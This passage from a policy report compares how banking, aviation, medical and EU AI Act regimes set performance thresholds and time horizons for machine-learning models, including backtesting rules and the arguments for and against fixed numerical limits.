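| EASA guidance | Explanations suited to crews and engineers | Detection of inputs outside the domain | Data that represent the whole domain |

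None of these regimes requires stationary data or a model that people can read in full. The ECB comes closest to requiring readability, by discouraging unnecessary complexity. The absence of these requirements fits the evidence, since models can stay accurate on changing data and readable models do not consistently stay accurate longer than opaque ones.

The US guidance does not mention bias, but fair-lending law prohibits discrimination and requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Because these rules are separate, someone who validates a model only for financial risk may miss opposite errors for two groups that cancel out in the total.

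Under the ECB guide, a bank whose staff decide which loans to label as defaults should check that they all apply the same standard. Otherwise, a model could lose accuracy after a change of staff even if borrowers behave as before. The other texts largely leave this source of bias to general data rules.

### Numerical tolerances and time horizons

No regime sets a general limit on how much a machine-learning model's performance may decline, or a number of years it must last. The OCC states in an appendix to its regulations that it intends to limit numerical thresholds in guidance and to present any it does use as examples.

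Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance, but the providers choose the figures. EASA's guidance also expects applicants to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for the data they collect in service. In medicine, the figures can come from an individual study. The 2018 trial of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, aimed to show that the system identified more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared more than 82.5% of those without it. The results were 87.2% and 90.7%. These figures described performance at the time of the trial and set no minimum for later years.

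Banking has one binding test for models of trading losses that sets both a tolerance and a time horizon. A bank predicts an amount that its losses should exceed on only 1% of trading days. It then counts the days in the past 250 on which its losses exceeded that amount. If there were five or more, its capital requirement rises.

With a correct model, losses would exceed the amount 2.5 times on average, and would do so five or more times by chance in about 11% of such periods. If losses exceeded it on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the count would still stay below five about 44% of the time. The threshold is therefore far from perfect, but everyone knows it in advance, and the bank cannot change it after a bad month.

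Loan models are harder to test this way, because borrowers take months or years to default and many default together in a recession. EU capital law requires at least five years of data for estimates of default rates. In the earlier example, where each year had a 10% chance of switching between good and bad conditions, the chance of five years all being the same kind is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The law therefore also requires estimates to reflect long-run average default rates, so the bank must estimate the effect of bad years that its data may not include.

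### Whether regulators should set thresholds

Fixed thresholds make companies easier to compare, prevent them from choosing convenient limits, and let developers know what to expect. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez cite industry surveys in which firms said uncertainty about supervisors' judgments might hinder innovation. Vague guidance can also work as a rule without being as clear as one. According to American Banker's piece on unanswered questions, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 legally counted as a rule, although regulators had issued it as guidance.

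It is hard to set one numerical threshold that works for different models and populations. If a regulator required every credit model to have an AUC of at least 0.65, the loan model would pass in a recession with an AUC of 0.68 while predicting only half of the defaults. A maximum Brier score of 0.10 would exclude it, but would also exclude a model with perfectly correct rates, which would score 0.120. A limit on calibration error would need to depend on the number of borrowers, because default rates in small groups vary more by chance.

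A poor threshold can also last for decades. Lenders still use the 1994 cutoffs for the population stability index, though those cutoffs have no clear link to harm. This is a bigger problem for technology that changes every few months. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece from June 2026, suggests that US regulators left out generative AI because it was changing too quickly for a fixed framework.

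The better approach for most models is to require each company to commit to its own figures before deployment and get independent approval for them. A change control plan does this for retraining, and the AI Act requires the commitment. Neither fully covers a model that stays the same while conditions change. For such a model, the company also has to commit to a schedule of checks and to what it will do if the model fails one.

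The US guidance allows a bank to do all of this but does not require it to set thresholds before seeing the results. If a model missed its target, the bank could widen the tolerance from two points to four, and the model would pass unless an internal reviewer objected.
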